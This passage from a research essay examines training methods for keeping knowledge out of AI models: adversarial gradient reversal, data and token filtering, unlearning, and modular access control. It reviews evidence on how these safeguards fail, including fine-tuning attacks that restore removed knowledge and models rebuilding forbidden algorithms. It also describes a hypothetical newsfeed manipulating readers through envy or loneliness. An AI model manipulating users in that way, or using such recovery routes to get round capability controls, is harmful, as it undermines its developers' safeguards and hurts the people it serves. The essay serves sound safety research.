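2. Measure how well a simple model, already known to be safe, predicts S. This is the baseline.
3. Train an adversary to predict S from the system's internal representation R.
4. If the adversary does better than the baseline, reverse the sign of the gradient that runs from the adversary back into R, so that training erases information about S. Otherwise leave R alone.

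The baseline is there because a system with no knowledge at all of the outside world would probably be useless. One way to write the loss is

E + β × max(0, D − D₀),

where E is the system's error on its task, D is the adversary's score as defined earlier, and D₀ is the baseline's score on the same scale. While D is above D₀, the second term pushes the encoder to hide S. Below D₀ its gradient is zero. If the adversary and the baseline both make the best use of their information, D − D₀ is the difference in mutual information, so the system may have as much information about S as the baseline has, but no more.

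One suggested use is a newsfeed that chooses posts to improve a social network's usage figures without learning more human psychology than a simple model has. Suppose the designers test for psychology with text conversations, and S is whether the next reply will be angry, which happens half the time. The simple model, used as the baseline, is right 70 per cent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 70 per cent, so its log-loss is 0.61. The designers then run the same conversations through the newsfeed system and train an adversary on the resulting representations. If the adversary is right 80 per cent of the time, with matching confidence, its log-loss is 0.50. Because this is lower than the baseline's, the reversed gradient changes the representation until the adversary's loss rises to 0.61.

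The threshold limits how much information about S the system represents, but not which clues it uses. If the baseline predicts anger from swear words, the newsfeed system could erase that harmless clue, keep a subtler one, such as signs that a reader is lonely, and still stay at 70 per cent. A stricter version would give the adversary the baseline's prediction along with R, much as Madras and colleagues gave theirs Y, and would penalise any information about S that R adds to that prediction.

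The task may also unavoidably leak more than the baseline. If someone could predict anger correctly 75 per cent of the time from the clicks alone, the designers would have to accept a worse newsfeed or raise the limit.

### Whether harm requires the knowledge

The argument for this kind of censoring has three premises: the harmful action needs certain knowledge, the designers can specify that knowledge, and the adversary can find it in R.

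The first premise is most likely to hold when S describes the harm itself. If R is independent of whether a post makes readers angry, then so is any ranking computed from R, and the newsfeed can't favour posts that make readers angry. But the ability to predict conversations is only a proxy for the ability to manipulate people. A system could be unable to predict conversations and still learn from clicks that a certain kind of headline works, without representing why.

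*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this premise for language models by training some of them without text about AI. A blocklist removed such text from 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web data and from a further 50 billion used later in training. The filtered models behaved badly less often than the unfiltered ones, so training text about AI affects how a model acts. However, adding synthetic text about AI systems behaving well, about 1 per cent of the training data, worked far better than filtering alone, so bad behaviour evidently didn't depend entirely on the removed text.

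Some harms do not depend mainly on knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language are different problems because models represent the two differently. It cites earlier evidence that a model trained to prefer polite answers keeps most of the internal features that promote toxicity and merely learns to bypass them. The premise that harm depends on knowledge looks most plausible for specialised technical knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, and much less plausible for manipulation, which people manage without any theory of psychology.

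### Specifying what to forbid

One objection to the second premise is that the adversary needs a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain. Without one, training finds the best solution that doesn't trigger this adversary. For example, a newsfeed that can't represent anger might exploit envy instead. For a similar reason, Song and Shmatikov criticised privacy rules that list attributes one by one.

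The best evidence that specification can work comes from filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to exclude biology that might help someone make a weapon. They built a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42 per cent of documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage. It removed 4.96 per cent of that stage's documents, compared with 9.36 per cent for the stronger filter.

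The filtered models had little knowledge of the excluded biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The protection also held when attackers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the excluded material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But this material was easier to filter because it has a distinctive vocabulary and experts had already collected documents and written test questions on the subject. Human psychology would be harder to filter because it has no such vocabulary and appears in almost every novel and email.

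Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens from the training data. This reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, token filtering slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. They also found that filtering can tolerate mistakes in the labels if the model gets enough training. This partly answers *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which calls good labels at scale a critical challenge and instead tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to chosen weights. Both methods still require someone to specify the unwanted subject in advance.

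Excluding the text specified as dangerous may also fail to exclude the dangerous ability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on safe data, drawn independently of the harmful data, has no mutual information with the harmful data. Yet the safe data may support the same harmful task. For example, a model that has never read about a particular poison could still work out a good deal about it from ordinary chemistry.

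### Finding what remains

Classifiers trained afterwards have often recovered censored information from encoders that defeated their own adversary, so the third premise needs a separate test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a test that reads a model's internal states to estimate whether it recognises a fact. After researchers used a standard unlearning method on Google's Gemma 2 9B, its recognition score fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for facts unknown to the model. When they removed only cybersecurity knowledge in another run, the score for that subject fell to 0.34. Scores for biology and chemistry fell less, from 0.91 to 0.68 and from 0.76 to 0.51, and the test could still detect knowledge of both, so the erasure mainly affected its target. Unlearned models from other sources had lost more knowledge than intended.

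A low score shows only that this readout failed. Fine-tuning is a stricter test because it changes the model's weights until the ability returns. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo earlier safeguards. But the model also learns the subject afresh during fine-tuning, so it is useful to compare its learning speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge.

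Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made that comparison in *DETER*, using a method closely related to gradient reversal. They filtered medical text out of the training data, then alternated ordinary training steps with steps that raised the model's error on medical text. The reversed gradient comes from the model's own predictions, so there is no separate adversary. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as to do the same for a model trained with filtering alone. This is strong evidence that suppression during training can do more than hide knowledge from one readout, though an attacker with enough medical text can still restore the knowledge.

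Such comparisons depend on the attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that, in one comparison, the apparent advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could disappear or reverse after preprocessing that took little compute and left each model's outputs unchanged. How easily an attacker recovers an ability can therefore depend on how the weights are arranged as well as on what information they contain.

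The adversary may also find knowledge that it cannot remove cleanly, because knowledge about one thing is partly knowledge about others. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) studies this problem in image generators. After developers erase a concept, prompts that never name it can still bring it back through related words, as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" suggest a horse. Erasure also damages neighbouring concepts that developers meant to keep. *Pristine Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by having a model learn unsafe concepts in a detachable branch from the start, but reports that these concepts separate poorly unless training explicitly controls the split.

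### The pressure to learn it again

Another objection is that censoring does not remove the incentive to learn the forbidden knowledge. If knowing psychology helps a system improve the newsfeed, the task still rewards learning it, and the penalty only makes it less attractive. A system that does engineering inside a sealed box has a strong incentive to learn obvious facts about what is just outside, and a weaker incentive to learn subtle facts until it knows the obvious ones. Censoring the obvious facts might therefore stop it early from learning about the outside, but nobody should rely on this with an extremely capable system.

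Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models rebuild missing knowledge when a task requires it. They trained three language models to stop revealing one of 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They then gave the models programming problems that required an equally fast algorithm, and let them run code and revise their answers. The table shows how often the models succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms.

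| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms at least once, and the Gemma model solved the problems for Dijkstra's algorithm 88.3 per cent of the time. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with the lowest difficulty ratings and none of the six with the highest. Some of these successes may reflect leftover memory, since the training rewarded models for not disclosing an algorithm, which doesn't guarantee that they forgot it. But these models are small, and a stronger one would probably rebuild more.

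The last column of the table shows a problem for any method that limits only what a model learns. The models could often use the algorithm once the prompt explained it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also use dangerous biology that appeared in their prompts, for example through a search tool. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, therefore proposes controls on the whole system, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, in addition to controls on training data and learning.

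### Permitting only listed knowledge

One reply to both objections is to erase everything except knowledge on an approved list. The designers would first need a form of censoring that removes all knowledge. They could train the system until an adversary can't predict anything about its inputs, past or future, or can't tell its outputs from random bits. They would then exempt whatever is relevant to the permitted domain. A system could pass the random-bits test and still hold knowledge, because an encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the key.

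Let W be the permitted information. The adversary receives both W and the representation R, and tries to predict the whole input X. The parts of R that W already provides don't improve its prediction, so training leaves them in place and erases the rest. Designers therefore don't have to list in advance the concepts to erase, such as anger or envy.

The difficulty is now in choosing the list, because the approved data may imply a domain that is too narrow or too broad, and the designers may not know which beforehand. If W contains the newsfeed's click records, the system is allowed to represent whatever they reveal about readers' weaknesses, but it can't learn what any particular reader likes if W contains only the topics of the posts.

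One proposed test involves translation. A system that learns to translate between languages A and B, and between B and C, may also be able to translate between A and C without training on that pair. The aim would be to prevent only this last skill. But anyone could still use the system to translate from A to B and then from B to C, so permitting the first two skills in effect permits the third.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical form of permission. The method adds modules to a language model and trains them to specialise in subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The operator can then switch off the modules a user doesn't need, so a virologist and a programmer get different abilities from the same model. With five sets of permissions, the model cost a fifth as much to train as five separately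 filtered models. The method depends on each subject's knowledge staying in its module, which the results in *Pristine Models* give some reason to doubt. It also restricts only labelled subjects. Everything else the model has learned, including anything about human psychology, stays in the shared network for every user.
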